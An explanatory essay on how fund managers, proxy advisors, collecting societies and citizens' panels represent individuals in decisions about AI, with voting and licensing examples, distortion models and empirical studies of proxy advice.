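# Can intermediary institutions faithfully represent individuals' preferences about AI use?

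## Who speaks for individuals when decisions about AI are made?

Intermediary institutions are organisations that decide, vote, license or speak for many people who do not act themselves. An investment fund votes the shares bought with its savers' money. A collecting society sells permission to use the work of thousands of creators. A citizens' panel tells a government what the public thinks about a question. Such institutions existed before modern AI, but in the past few years they have begun to act on how companies sell AI systems, which books developers may use to train them, and what rules the state should make. The people they represent mostly take no part in this. How well the institutions represent them depends a good deal on who acts at each step between the person and the decision.

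### A saver, a novelist and a citizen

Someone who puts money into a Vanguard index fund every month has a small stake in Microsoft without having chosen it, because the fund buys shares in every company on a published list. A share normally carries a vote at the company's annual meeting, where shareholders elect directors and decide on proposals from the board or other shareholders. Shareholders rarely attend and instead vote by proxy, which means authorising someone else to cast the vote. Because the fund owns the Microsoft shares, the vote belongs to the fund rather than the saver.

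In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on how well the company stops customers from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights or the laws of war. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's board and Glass Lewis opposed the proposal, while Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) supported it. Glass Lewis and ISS are proxy advisors, firms that recommend to investors how to vote at company meetings. The finance scholar Shu estimates in *The proxy advisory industry* that ISS had 48 percent of the market in 2021 and Glass Lewis 42 percent, measured by the assets of the funds they advise. The proposal won 26.34 percent of the votes cast, according to Microsoft's final count (2025).

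The saver's shares were almost certainly not among the 26 percent voted in favour. Vanguard's *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report* describes an in-house team that voted the shares under a written policy. That year the team considered 241 shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters at American companies, and the funds supported none of them. Savers who chose a different voting policy through Vanguard's Investor Choice programme are the exception. For other savers, the fund owns the shares and the stewardship team decides how to vote them, with recommendations from proxy advisors. Most shareholder proposals are requests, so Microsoft's directors would usually decide what to do even if a majority voted in favour.

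Two savers with the same opinions about AI could have opposite votes cast on their behalf because they use different fund managers. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) covers 15 shareholder resolutions on AI at American companies. Vanguard and State Street backed none of them and BlackRock backed one, while Fidelity, MFS and Principal each backed more than 70 percent of those they voted on.

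The Microsoft proposal comes back on 8 December 2026. A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, have filed it again, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The saver's representative has changed in the meantime. Vanguard has split its stewardship team in two and now assigns its global index funds' votes to Vanguard Capital Management Investment Stewardship. The change required no action from the saver, who may well not know about it.

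A novelist is represented through a longer chain of institutions. A collecting society licenses many creators' works together and pays them the proceeds, so users don't have to find each author. British writers join the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) and publishers join Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS). Both societies are members of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which deals with users. In April 2025, the two societies agreed that CLA should develop a licence for generative AI, according to the publishers' association ALPSP in *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The licence would cover training a model, fine-tuning it (further training on selected text) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and feeds them to the model as it answers. CLA initially aimed for the third quarter of 2025,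 but later gave 2026 and said the licence would be opt-in.

The novelist authorises ALCS, ALCS works with CLA, and CLA sells a licence to an AI developer. The publisher takes part in the same licence separately and may also make its own deals with developers, which CLA designed the scheme to allow. CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a UK parliamentary committee that such deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishing houses and news organisations, which is why the agency wanted an option for everyone else.

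An ALCS survey partly records what novelists themselves want. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81 percent of respondents would welcome a collective licence, 72 percent wanted to keep a right to opt out, and 77 percent did not know whether anyone had already used their work to train AI. The last figure is a reason for a little caution about the other two, since many respondents were judging a market whose effect on their own books they could not see.

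Citizens can be represented in decisions about AI without joining any organisation. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether the public would let AI developers train on copyrighted books unless the author objects. In the usual arrangement, it hires an organiser, who invites several thousand households and selects about forty people from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The organiser also picks the experts and writes the briefing. Facilitators run the discussions, someone drafts a report, and the ministry is free to follow it or not. The report attributes a view to "the public", which includes citizens who did not take part, and even the participants' views reach the ministry through the drafter's account of them.

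The British government put almost this question to an open consultation instead. According to CLA, 88 percent of those who used the online survey wanted licensing in all cases, and 3 percent backed the government's preferred option, a copyright exception that would let rights holders withdraw their works. CLA, which sells licences, called this overwhelming support. But anyone could respond, and people with a stake had the most reason to, so the figures are poor evidence of what citizens in general want, though good evidence of what the respondents wanted. A panel drawn by lot avoids that problem but depends more on its organiser.

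### Delegates and trustees

If the saver would have voted for the Microsoft report, whether Vanguard has failed them depends on what a representative is supposed to do. Political theorists have argued about this since at least the eighteenth century, when Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that the man they elected was a member of Parliament, not of Bristol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes a **delegate**, who follows the preferences of the people represented, from a **trustee**, who follows their own judgment about the right course of action. In the cases here, a trustee judges what serves those people best.

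In the classic treatment, *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin first argues that a representative need not do whatever the absent person would have done. Suppose Jones, who is bad with numbers, sends a representative to a business conference about finance. Jones would have panicked and probably chosen badly, but the representative has no duty to do the same. The representative's duty must then be to do what Jones wants or to do what is good for Jones.

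"Act as they would" is also harder to interpret when one representative acts for many people. In voting, it can at least mean siding with the majority, but Pitkin doubts that it means anything definite for deliberating, bargaining or speaking. The fund casts a vote, so there is a clear fact about whether it matched its savers. CLA has to negotiate a price and terms that no novelist has in mind beforehand, and a panel has to decide what to say. Partly for this reason, the evidence on funds is likely to be cleaner than the evidence on CLA or panels.

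Pitkin thinks each camp is partly right. The representative must act with some independence, but the represented must also, in some sense, be acting through them. A good representative can depart from people's wishes occasionally but not persistently. Pitkin lists several rules between the two extremes, and two of them fit present practice surprisingly well. Under one, the representative acts on a best guess about what people want until they send instructions. A fund with a standing policy comes close to this if savers can choose another policy and the standing one really is a guess about their wishes. Under the other, the representative uses discretion in ordinary business but must consult people before doing anything new or controversial. Under that rule, a society that has licensed photocopying for decades and now turns to AI training would have to ask its members first.

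Below, we judge intermediaries by the delegate standard and note where the trustee standard would give a different verdict. We chose the delegate standard mostly because it is easier to check, since we can ask people what they want and compare their answers with what the intermediary does. What is good for them is a matter of judgment, and the intermediary is usually the one judging. Vanguard, for example, said many of the 241 proposals were too prescriptive or not justified by their financial importance to the company. Those are a trustee's reasons, and they may be sound, since a saver's main interest in an index fund is presumably the return. But they don't show what the savers would have said. A society could likewise argue that developers will train on its members' books regardless, and that a fee is better than no fee, even if most members would rather refuse.

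The trustee's best reply is that people delegate because they have not studied the question, so their raw opinions are a poor guide. This is a fair point, and the definition of **faithful representation** allows for it, since an intermediary represents people faithfully when it does what they would choose if they were informed and asked. Under that definition, what counts is what Jones would want after a patient explanation of the figures, not Jones's panic. However, nobody observes informed preferences directly. A researcher has to brief people before asking them, and whoever writes the briefing has some influence over the answers.

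### Mandates and defaults

**Distortion** is the gap between what the intermediary does and what the people it acts for would choose. Two features of the arrangement strongly affect its size.

The first is the **mandate**, meaning the rights or decisions that a person has handed over, and their limits. People can give a mandate with little deliberate choice. The saver bought a cheap way to own many companies, and the voting power went along with the purchase. A novelist's mandate to a collecting society is more deliberate but may predate generative AI by twenty years. The law can also create a mandate without the creator's signature. WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), the UN intellectual property agency's handbook on collecting societies, covers mandatory and "extended" management, where this happens, as well as the voluntary kind.

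The second is the **default**, which is what happens to a person's vote or work when the person does nothing. Most people do nothing most of the time, often sensibly (this is called rational apathy), so the default often decides the outcome. In Microsoft's 2025 shareholder vote, for example, brokers held about 1.14 billion shares whose owners sent no voting instructions. Those shares counted for neither side on the human rights proposal. On the choice of auditor, the rules let brokers vote uninstructed shares as they saw fit, and all 1.14 billion were counted, making up 18 percent of the shares represented at the meeting. Index funds have a third default, in which the manager votes the saver's portion under its own policy.

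A licence can be **opt-in**, which includes people only after they agree, or **opt-out**, which includes them unless they object. Suppose that 81 of 100 novelists want their books in an AI licence, a number borrowed from the ALCS figure on welcoming a collective scheme, which is not quite the same thing. Under opt-in, if only 25 of the 81 sign up, the other 56 are left out although they wanted to be in. Under opt-out, if only 5 of the 19 unwilling novelists object, 14 are included against their wishes. Opt-out produces a quarter as many mismatches, but that count doesn't measure how much each one matters. The 56 have missed a payment and can still join next year, while the 14 have had their work used without real consent, and it is hard to remove a book from a trained model.

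### Measuring distortion

Any audit of a real body would need to start with some count of how often its decisions differ from its members' views. The auditor could brief a sample of members and ask how they would decide each question. The auditor would then calculate how often the body's decision differs from the majority view, and how often it differs from each person's own view, averaged over everyone.

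Imagine a fund that votes no on five AI proposals, and a survey of 100 of its savers.

| Proposal | Savers wanting yes | Savers wanting no | Fund's vote | Against the majority? | Savers who disagree with the vote | Fewest who could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | No | Yes | 80 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 45 | No | Yes | 55 | 45 |
| C | 52 | 48 | No | Yes | 52 | 48 |
| D | 30 | 70 | No | No | 30 | 30 |
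| E | 10 | 90 | No | No | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | | 3 of 5 | 227 of 500 | 153 of 500 |

The fund goes wrong 60 percent of the time on the first measure, and on the second it left 45.4 percent of individual views unmet. Some of those unmet views were unavoidable, because a single vote cannot satisfy members who disagree. Even a fund that followed the majority every time would have left 30.6 percent unmet. The avoidable part is therefore 14.8 percentage points, or 74 views out of 500, and Proposal A accounts for 60 of the 74. When a majority share *p* of members wants yes and the body decides no, the avoidable part is 2*p* − 1, which is large for lopsided questions and close to zero for even ones. By this measure, a fund that defied narrow majorities all year could do less harm than one that once ignored its savers on something they nearly all agreed about. If each person can have their own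 outcome, the remaining 30.6 percent becomes avoidable too.

With 100 respondents, the margin of error near an even split is about ten points either way, so the survey cannot reliably show that majorities exist on B and C. It shows one clear mismatch and two possible ones. With 1,000 respondents, the margin would shrink to about three points, enough to establish a majority on B but not on C.

Representation also depends on whether savers are counted by head or by the money they have invested. Company law counts shares. If 60 savers with £1,000 each want a fund to vote yes and 40 savers with £10,000 each want it to vote no, a no vote follows the owners of 87 percent of the money but goes against 60 percent of the savers. Faithful representation, as defined above, is about people, so counting heads is the natural choice here, though a fund manager could reasonably object that savers with more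 at stake should have more weight.

Finally, a comparison of votes can only cover questions that came to a vote. Amazon tried to exclude seven shareholder proposals from its 2026 ballot, and none of them went to a vote. The US securities regulator, the SEC, had stopped reviewing such exclusions that season (Glass Lewis, *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). A year earlier, when the SEC was still reviewing them, four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude reached shareholders. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 while the SEC moves to end its oversight (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). If a company drops a proposal before the meeting, the savers who wanted it lose, but their fund's voting record doesn't show it.

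## When does delegating work better than asking everyone?

An institution could avoid much of this distortion by briefing the people it represents and asking them before each decision. Few do, because asking is expensive and most people have good reasons not to spend time answering.

### The cost of an informed vote

Political scientists often assume that a person votes when *P* × *B* − *C* + *D* is above zero. *P* is the chance that their vote changes the result, and *B* is what the better result is worth to them. *C* is the cost of voting, including the time to learn about the question, and *D* is any satisfaction from voting itself. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) applied the formula to Americans who own shares directly. The median account in its data owned about 0.13 millionths of a company.

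In a company worth $50 billion, that stake comes to $6,500. If the right result in a vote would raise the company's value by 1 percent, which would be a lot for one vote, *B* is $65. If the shareholder needs three hours to read the proposal and the arguments, and values an hour at $20, *C* is $60. Even someone certain of deciding the vote would gain only $5. With a more realistic *P*, say 0.13 in a million, the same as the shareholder's fraction of the company, the expected gain before subtracting *C* is less than a thousandth of a cent.

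**Rational apathy** means not voting, or not studying the question, because one's vote is so unlikely to matter. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described shareholders' passivity as blameworthy but inevitable. Law-and-economics scholars later saw it as a sensible choice, according to The Activist Investor's *Everything is Rational Apathy* (2024). In Brav and colleagues' data, about one account in nine voted anyway, which they attribute partly to satisfactions like *D*.

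Apathetic people may not know what they want. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that an apathetic voter "refuses to get enough information to discover his true views" (reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2017). This makes faithful representation a difficult standard to apply, because the informed preferences that an institution ought to follow may not exist until somebody gathers the information needed to form them.

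The case for apathy weakens if voters care about other people. In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), Toby Ord describes a proof that, unless an election is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. That chance is still tiny in a large country. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) puts it at 1 in 60 million for the average American voter in the 2008 presidential election. But the number of people who benefit grows about as fast as the chance shrinks. In the shareholder's case, the whole company gains $500 million, and 0.13 millionths of that is $65, slightly more than the cost of the reading. So studying the proposal could be barely worthwhile for someone who valued other shareholders' money as much as their own. Few people probably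 do, and the calculation assumes that three hours of reading lead to the right answer. Ord's proof concerns elections with equal votes, so applying it to shares is only an analogy.

### Spread, bias and error

Most people won't study every question, so an institution that does may serve them better than they would serve themselves. A simple model shows when this is true.

Suppose each of several novelists has a price at which they would license a book for AI training if they were fully informed. Call novelist *i*'s price *x*ᵢ and the average of these prices *m*. A collecting society sets one price, *a*, for everyone. Measure each novelist's loss by the square of the gap between the price they wanted and the price they got. The average loss is then

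variance of the *x*ᵢ + (*a* − *m*)²

Each gap *x*ᵢ − *a* equals (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *a*). Squaring and averaging these gaps cancels the cross terms, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The average squared gap is therefore the spread of people's wishes, which no single price can remove, plus the square of the society's bias.

If the novelists set their own prices, the variance of their wishes and the squared bias no longer add to the loss, but the novelists make mistakes because they know little about what developers pay. If their errors average zero and have variance *s*², their average loss is *s*². Delegating is better when the variance of their wishes plus the squared bias is less than *s*².

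In the cases below, the novelists' own errors have a standard deviation of £15, so *s*² is 225.

| Prices five novelists want | Society's price | Variance | Squared bias | Loss if the society decides | Loss if each decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90, £95, £100, £105, £110 | £105 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 225 |
| £90, £95, £100, £105, £110 | £120 | 50 | 400 | 450 | 225 |
| £40, £70, £100, £130, £160 | £105 | 1,800 | 25 | 1,825 | 225 |

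Delegating to the society works better than asking every novelist when the novelists want similar prices and the society's figure is within about £13 of their average. If their preferred prices vary widely, asking everyone works better, even when the society gets the average exactly right.

These illustrative numbers rest on simplifying assumptions. Real errors may not average out to zero, a price that is too low may hurt more than one that is too high, and squaring the gaps is a convention. The calculation also leaves out the value of the novelists' time, and including it would favour the society.

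### Divisible and single decisions

The novelists could each have their own price because licensing one author's books is a **divisible decision**, one that people can make separately. A **single decision** binds everyone to the same outcome, such as a law on AI training or the price of a blanket licence that covers a society's whole catalogue for one fee.

When a single decision applies to everyone, people who want different things all get the same result, so the variance term is the same whoever decides and only the bias can change. Suppose the society asks 1,000 members to name a price and adopts the average answer. Mistakes that differ from member to member mostly cancel, leaving a squared error of *s*²/1,000. The average is typically off by about 50p, compared with £5 when the society decided alone. Mistakes that members share don't cancel. If they have all read the same inflated report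 of what developers pay and ask for £10 too much, the average is £10 too high, and the society does better by deciding alone. On single decisions, then, a well-informed body is useful mainly for correcting errors that people have in common.

Briefing a random sample takes less time to correct them. If members' wishes range only from £90 to £110, asking 100 members gives a typical error of under £2 and takes 300 hours of reading instead of 3,000.

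When a decision is divisible, a body can reduce the spread without making everyone an expert. For example, the society could offer the scattered novelists a menu of £55, £100 and £145. If each picks the price nearest to what they want, the average loss falls from 1,825 to 180, below the 225 from choosing alone. They still have to pick correctly, but that is easier than working out a price from nothing.

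A fund's vote involves some decisions that can be made separately for each saver and others that have one result for everyone. Pass-through voting lets savers direct the votes on their portion of the fund's shares according to their own views. But whether Microsoft publishes a human rights report is a single decision, so every saver gets the same result.

Licensing is also less divisible than it looks. If developers can train on other people's novels instead, the price one novelist can get depends on what the others accept. Authors bargain collectively partly because of this dependence, which the loss formula omits.

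### Majorities of majorities

Many people reach a decision through more than one institution, and information can disappear at each step. Suppose nine people vote in three groups of three, and each group then casts one vote for its majority's choice.

| Group | Yes | No | Group's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Total | 4 | 5 | Yes, by 2 to 1 |

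When nine people vote in three groups of three and each group reports only which side won, four people can outvote five. If the four yes voters are assigned to groups at random, this happens in 27 of the 126 possible arrangements, or about 21 percent. Adding layers lets even smaller minorities win. With 27 people and one more layer of threes, eight can outvote nineteen. The problem disappears if every group reports its vote count, which a fund could do by splitting its votes to match its investors' preferences.

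In *The distortion of distributed voting*, Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019) give the 2016 American presidential election as a real case. Donald Trump won with 46.1 percent of the vote to Hillary Clinton's 48.2 percent, because the states choose the president. The paper belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In this field, "distortion" also means the total value to everyone of the best option divided by the total value of the option that won, in the worst possible case.

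Suppose three equal groups choose among options A, B and C, and each person divides one point of value among them. People in the first group value all three equally, and the group happens to pick B. People in the second put their whole point on A, and the group picks A. People in the third give half a point each to A and C, and the group picks C. Each option has won one group, and the tie-break may favour B. Adding up the average value in each group, A scores 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 1.83 and B scores 0.33, so A is worth 5.5 times as much as B. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible ratio between the best option and the winner with three options and three equal groups that know their members' exact values. If everyone were in a single pool, the same rule would pick A. For *m* options and *k* equal groups, the limit is 1 + *mk*/2, so it rises with the number of groups.

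Other theorists place people and options on a map and use distance to measure how poorly an option suits someone. If options A and B are two miles apart, with half the people living at A and the other half midway but very slightly closer to B, ballots that only rank the options split evenly. If the rule then picks B, people are on average 1.5 miles from the winner, three times the 0.5 miles they would be from A. A rule that breaks ties towards A fails in the mirror-image case. Without using chance, no ranking-based rule can guarantee that the average distance to the winner is less than 3 times the average distance to the best option, and since 2020 theorists have known rules that guarantee a ratio of 3. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports that the best known lottery guarantees a ratio of 2.1248 and that no lottery can guarantee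 one below 2.1126.

If the people who live at A form one group and the people midway form another, and both groups know the exact distances, one group reports A and the other reports B. Whoever combines the reports sees an even split again, because the grouping has lost the same information that the ranked ballots did. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021) prove in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice* that, even when the groups have full information, the best guarantee for such two-stage choices is an average distance at most 3 times the lowest possible. If voters only rank the options, the best guaranteed ratio is between 7 and 11. The upper figure comes from their proof that two stages with ratios α and β have a joint ratio of at most α + β + αβ, which is 11 for ratios of 3 and 2.

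Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, left the gap between 7 and 11 open but showed that lotteries at both stages bring the ratio down to just under 3. Each group adopts the favourite option of one random member, and a second lottery picks one group's option. If the groups are the same size, this amounts to drawing one person from the whole population, so the grouping does not worsen the ratio.

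These are worst cases, and ordinary votes will usually do much better, but they are still a reason to check what each institution in a chain passes on. For example, when ALCS represents its novelists to CLA, it could report how many members want a licence and how strongly, or only a single position.

### Keeping the vote or handing it over

*Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) finds, surprisingly, that savers tend to gain from delegating when they want different things, and from voting for themselves when they differ mainly in what they know.

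In their model, a fund owns a company on behalf of investors with one share each, and a proposal passes if a majority of the shares vote for it. The proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the value of every share by 1. The fund manager receives a signal about which it will do, and the signal is right with probability *p*. If the proposal passes, investor *i* also gets a positive or negative private value *x*ᵢ, for instance from its environmental effects. Private values average zero, and the manager doesn't know them. The Malenkos compare what happens when the manager votes every share, when all investors must vote, and when each investor chooses whether to delegate.

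If investors share the same goals and differ only in their information, the best system lets each of them choose whether to vote or delegate. Poorly informed investors then delegate while well-informed ones vote, and the choice that is best for each investor is also best for the group.

The result changes when investors know nothing about the proposal but have different private values. An investor's decision matters only when the other votes split evenly. In that case, an investor with a positive private value *x* who votes yes gets *x* on average, because the proposal is as likely to be good as bad. If they delegate, the proposal passes only when the manager's signal is favourable, which happens half the time. It is then worth 2*p* − 1 + *x* on average. Delegating is better when half of that exceeds *x*, which means *x* is below 2*p* − 1. By symmetry, investors with negative values delegate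 when *x* is above 1 − 2*p*. With *p* at 0.75, everyone whose private value lies between −0.5 and 0.5 delegates.

When investors with strong views keep their votes, those votes don't use the manager's information, and this loss affects the other investors too. In an example with five investors and *p* at 0.75, full delegation yields 0.25 per share. Letting investors choose whether to delegate yields 0.2518 if each has a 60 percent chance of being moderate enough to do so, but 0.2411 if views are more polarised and the chance falls to 30 percent.

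There is also an opposite effect. When a vote is close, the investors who kept their votes must mostly be against the manager's side, so one more delegated vote helps override them. This effect matters more if a few investors feel very strongly and the moderates stay moderate. Letting investors choose whether to delegate then works better than full delegation, and making everyone vote can work better than both.

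The polarised example is a problem for the delegate standard. Under choice, every share is voted as its owner would vote if they knew the manager's signal, because moderates would follow it and the others would ignore it, so distortion in the votes is zero. Under full delegation, an average of about 35 percent of the shares are voted against their owners' wishes, yet investors end up nearly 4 percent better off. Which system is more faithful depends on whether a representative should cast the vote people would cast or seek the result they would prefer.

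The comparison also depends heavily on how much the manager knows. If *p* falls from 0.75 to 0.55 in the polarised example, the Malenkos' formula gives about 0.15 per share for choice and 0.05 for full delegation. For AI proposals, *p* may be the most important number in the model, and nobody has measured it. A manager probably knows more than a saver about Microsoft's finances, but perhaps not much more about whether Microsoft should report on the military use of its cloud services.

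*p* can also change with the voting system. The manager pays for research but keeps only a fee, so when fewer investors delegate, the manager has less reason to do research, and investors then have less reason to delegate. Even when everyone shares the same goals, the model has one equilibrium in which all investors delegate and the manager does research, and another in which none delegate and the manager does no research. The Activist Investor points out that institutions can be rationally apathetic too.

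Brav, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, think it implausible that ordinary savers in mutual funds have information that managers lack. They want investors to be able to choose how their shares are voted so that votes match preferences, but they also want managers to keep enough votes to make research worthwhile. If they are right about savers, the benefit of pooling scattered information through voting choice mostly applies to large clients such as pension funds.

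### Where bias comes from

The other source of loss under delegation is the bias term, (*a* − *m*)². One cause is a conflict of interest, as when a fund manager wants to keep the company whose shares it votes as a client, or has personal views on social questions. In an extension of the Malenkos' model, a manager who gains when a proposal passes sometimes votes yes despite an unfavourable signal. Letting investors take back their votes makes this worse, because opponents of the proposal leave and the remaining delegators mostly agree with the manager, who then has less reason to hold back. A collecting society whose critics opt out could become more biased in the same way.

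Another cause is pressure from an intense minority. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2024) models competing proxy advisors, some of whose clients care much more than others about voting correctly. A later version, *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), gives a public pension fund under scrutiny from politicians, unions and the media as an example of a client that cares more. Advisors tailor advice to their average investor, which can tilt the election towards what a minority wants.

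Suppose 90 of a society's 100 members want a price of £20 and ten want £80. Each member's loss is the squared difference between the price set and the price they want. If the society sets the price at the average, £26, the average loss is 324. If each of the ten lobbies nine times as hard as each of the other 90, and the society weights opinions by lobbying, the price is £50 and the average loss rises to 900. The extra weight may be fair if the ten have more at stake, like savers with more money in a fund, but they may just be better organised.

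Asking everyone can still give an unrepresentative result, because some people are more likely to answer than others. For example, shareholders with unpopular views have a stronger reason to vote. In *Free riders and Underdogs*, Cvijanovic, Groen-Xu and Zachariadis (2020) estimate that support for a proposal among those who vote differs on average by 21 percent from its popularity among all shareholders. An institution that consults its members would have to follow up with the ones who didn't reply.

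## Do proxy advisors move votes away from what investors want?

Bias is easier to study in proxy advice than in most kinds of delegation, because American mutual funds must publish their votes every year. An advisor can change many votes without distorting any, if the new votes are the ones informed investors would have cast. Evidence that advisors are powerful therefore doesn't show whether they represent investors badly.

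### How a recommendation becomes a vote

A large fund manager has to vote on far more questions than its staff can study. Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, cite 80,000 items a year for the pension manager TIAA-CREF and 169,000 votes for Vanguard. At ten minutes each, Vanguard's votes would take about 28,000 hours, a year's work for sixteen full-time employees. Vanguard can afford that, but a small manager tracking the same index probably can't.

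ISS and Glass Lewis sell such managers advice and a system for casting votes. Records from several public pension funds suggest that ISS charged about $69,000 on average for advice alone and $161,000 for vote execution. Many customers may therefore care more about the system than about the advice.

Proxy advisors base every recommendation on a policy. Under a **benchmark policy**, also called a house policy, the advisor applies its own rules and gives every client the same recommendation. A thematic policy follows a particular outlook, such as concern for sustainability. Under a custom policy, the client writes the rules and the advisor applies them to each company. A custom policy gives the client the most control, but only over questions the client foresaw. A policy written in 2019 is unlikely to cover a vote about a report on military uses of cloud AI.

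The advisor can then fill in the fund's ballot before anyone at the fund has looked at it. **Robovoting** means mechanically casting the votes the advisor recommends. Matsusaka and Shu call a fund a robovoter if it followed its advisor more than 99 percent of the time in a year. They found that 16.5 percent of ISS's customers and 8.3 percent of Glass Lewis's were robovoters. Shu reports that the practice is growing, especially among smaller investors and those that offer index funds.

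The pre-filled ballot seems to work as a default. Some investors buy advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis but vote through only one firm's system. Shu found that those on ISS's system agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those on Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Since these investors had both firms' advice, convenience probably explains part of the gap. Some may also have picked the system of the firm they already trusted more.

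### How many votes an advisor moves

Simply comparing proxy advisors' recommendations with vote results exaggerates the advisors' influence, because shareholders can see the same problems the advisors see. Suppose directors normally get 95 percent support, and one who missed most board meetings gets 60 percent after ISS, a proxy advisor, recommends voting against them. If support would have fallen to 66 percent without the recommendation, ISS caused only 6 points of the 35-point drop.

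Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, tried to separate the two effects in uncontested director elections, where nobody runs against the board's candidates. After controlling for company and director features that investors care about, they estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts 6 to 10 percent of the votes. Earlier estimates and press accounts ranged from about 14 percent to a third or more. Of the other three advisors they studied, only Glass Lewis seemed to affect votes. They think ISS has much of its influence because it gathers facts that its subscribers consider important, which is what a faithful intermediary would do.

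Controls only remove the factors that researchers measure. Malenko and Shen (2016) avoided this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's guidelines for votes on executive pay, in which shareholders say whether they approve of top managers' pay. ISS examined companies more closely if their shareholder returns fell below the cutoff. Companies just below and just above it are almost the same, except that those just below are more likely to get a negative recommendation. If they are 20 percentage points more likely to get one, for example, and their support is 5 points lower on average, then a negative recommendation lowers support by 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 points. The 20 and 5 are made up, but Malenko and Shen also found a drop of roughly 25 points for 2010 and 2011.

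Their design is the most convincing of these, but it covers a narrow group of companies in the first years of regular pay votes. Shareholders then had little experience of judging pay and may have relied on ISS more than they would in a director election.

Shu compared investors who voted on the same proposal, which holds the proposal's merits constant. Funds don't usually disclose which advisor they use, but the advisors' systems prepare the form on which funds report their votes, and each advisor formats it differently. Shu identified each fund's advisor from the formatting and checked the results against funds' prospectuses. When ISS recommended voting against a director, its customers were 20 percentage points more likely to do so than investors who did not subscribe to ISS. The gap for Glass Lewis customers was 13 points.

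Shu's figures for ISS customers are compatible with Choi and colleagues' lower estimate for all shareholders. If ISS customers cast 48 percent of the votes, matching ISS's share of the market for advice to funds, a 20-point gap among them would move the total by about 10 points. The 48 percent assumption is too high, since many shares belong to people and institutions outside that market.

A fund might also choose ISS because it already agrees with ISS. Matsusaka and Shu looked at 19 funds that changed advisors because another fund company bought them. Those that moved to ISS became more likely to vote yes on common types of proposal, like ISS's other customers. The sample is small, and a new owner brings its own opinions as well as its advisor, so this is only weak evidence that the advice itself affects votes.

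AI proposals usually get well under half the vote, so influence of this size changes the level of support more than the result. Suppose Glass Lewis customers cast 42 percent of the votes on Microsoft's 2025 human rights proposal. If Glass Lewis had backed it and raised their support by 13 points, total support would have risen from 26 percent to about 32 percent. The proposal would still have failed, although a board may find 32 percent harder to ignore than 26 percent.

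### Comparing advised funds with informed ones

Measuring distortion requires knowing how funds would have voted if they had studied the question themselves. Matsusaka and Shu estimated this using visitor logs from EDGAR, the SEC website that publishes companies' proxy statements. Companies file these statements before each annual meeting, listing the proposals and the arguments about them. The logs record each visitor's partly disguised internet address. Matsusaka and Shu decoded the addresses, matched them to fund companies, and counted a fund company as informed about a vote if it had downloaded the proxy statement beforehand.

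They then compared funds that had neither downloaded the statement nor bought advice, funds that had only downloaded it, and funds that had only bought advice. Suppose 50 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, the informed funds, support a proposal. If 40 percent of the advised funds support it, the advice has moved them part of the way towards an informed vote. If 60 percent do, the advice has moved them away from an informed vote, and they would have been better off without it.

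The data cover 6 million votes by 155 fund companies on 305,709 election items from 2004 to 2017. On nine of the ten most common types of proposal, informed funds were less supportive than uninformed ones, by an average of 24.5 points. ISS customers were more supportive than uninformed funds on seven of the ten. Glass Lewis customers differed from uninformed funds in the same direction as informed funds on six types and in the opposite direction on three.

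Matsusaka and Shu repeated the comparison item by item and counted how often advice and information pushed votes in the same direction.

| Type of vote | ISS advice matched information | Glass Lewis advice matched information |
|---|---|---|
| Director elections | 47% | 54% |
| Pay proposals | 48% | 57% |
| Other proposals, apart from the ten common types | 45% | 57% |
| All items | 47% | 54% |

If the advice were random, the figures would be about 50 percent. The differences from 50 are small, though statistically reliable because the sample is so large. On a typical item, ISS's advice was only slightly worse than a coin toss as a guide to which way an informed fund would lean.

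The item-by-item estimates are also noisy, since 6 million votes over 305,709 items is only about 20 votes each. Both effects are measured against the same small group of uninformed funds, so if those funds happen to vote yes unusually often on an item, information and advice both appear to lower support. Chance alone should therefore make the two effects agree in direction slightly more than half the time, which makes ISS's 47 percent and Glass Lewis's 54 percent both slightly worse than they look.

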